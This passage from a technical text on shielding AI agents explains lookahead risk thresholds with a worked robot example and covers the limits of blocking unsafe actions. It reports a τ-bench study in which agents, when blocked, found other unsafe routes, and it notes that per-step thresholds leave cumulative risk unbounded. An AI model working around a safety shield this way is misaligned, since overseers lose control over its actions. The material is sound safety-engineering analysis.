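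Blocking can also stop an agent from finishing its work. Dantas and colleagues describe a study based on τ-bench in which a system blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. They caution that this finding comes from a single study. By contrast, Kamath and colleagues measured 71 to 75 percent utility in their experiments. The difference may be partly because Agent-C's rules cover those other routes and partly because it requests a compliant alternative.

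### Looking ahead before acting

Some actions are harmless now but make a later accident likely. A shield estimates this danger with a model of the environment and blocks actions whose risk is too high. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s, looking h steps ahead, as

risk(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · m_(h−1)(s′).

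Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and m_(h−1)(s′) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ within the remaining h−1 steps if later actions are chosen to make that probability as low as possible. One of their code examples uses a horizon of 15 steps and blocks actions with a risk above 0.05.

Suppose a robot can drive down the middle of a slippery path or along its edge. In the middle, it has a 10 percent chance of sliding to the edge, where even the safest next move has a 20 percent chance of a fall. Over 2 steps, the risk of a fall is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the middle and 0.2 for the edge, so the shield, with a threshold of 0.05, blocks only the edge. Over 1 step, both risks are 0 because a fall takes 2 steps, so the shield allows either route.

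The threshold applies to one decision and assumes the safest possible choices afterwards. An agent can therefore take a new 5 percent risk at every step, and after 20 such risks the chance of at least one accident is 64 percent. If every available action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one. Pranger and Könighofer say the shield provably enforces the threshold, but enforcing it does not limit the probability of an accident over a whole run.

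In a team, the shield can be built for the worst case, in which every agent outside its control acts as harmfully as possible. The current tool has to list every state of the model, so it works only for small systems. Such a model is rarely available in usable form for a team of language-model agents.

A goal such as F≤k dock poses a different problem, because blocking an action does not make the robot dock. A shield with a model can block any move that would leave too little time to dock. If the dock is 4 cells away and 6 steps remain, the robot can waste two steps, after which the shield allows only moves towards the dock. This works if the robot has to move at every step, nothing gets in its way and it started with enough time.

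A language-model agent can end the run or keep proposing calls that the shield rejects. If only completed calls count as steps, rejected calls don't advance the countdown, so an agent that keeps proposing them reaches neither the goal nor the deadline. Something other than the shield, such as a default reply from the system or a second agent, then has to supply the missing action, starting early enough to finish by step k.
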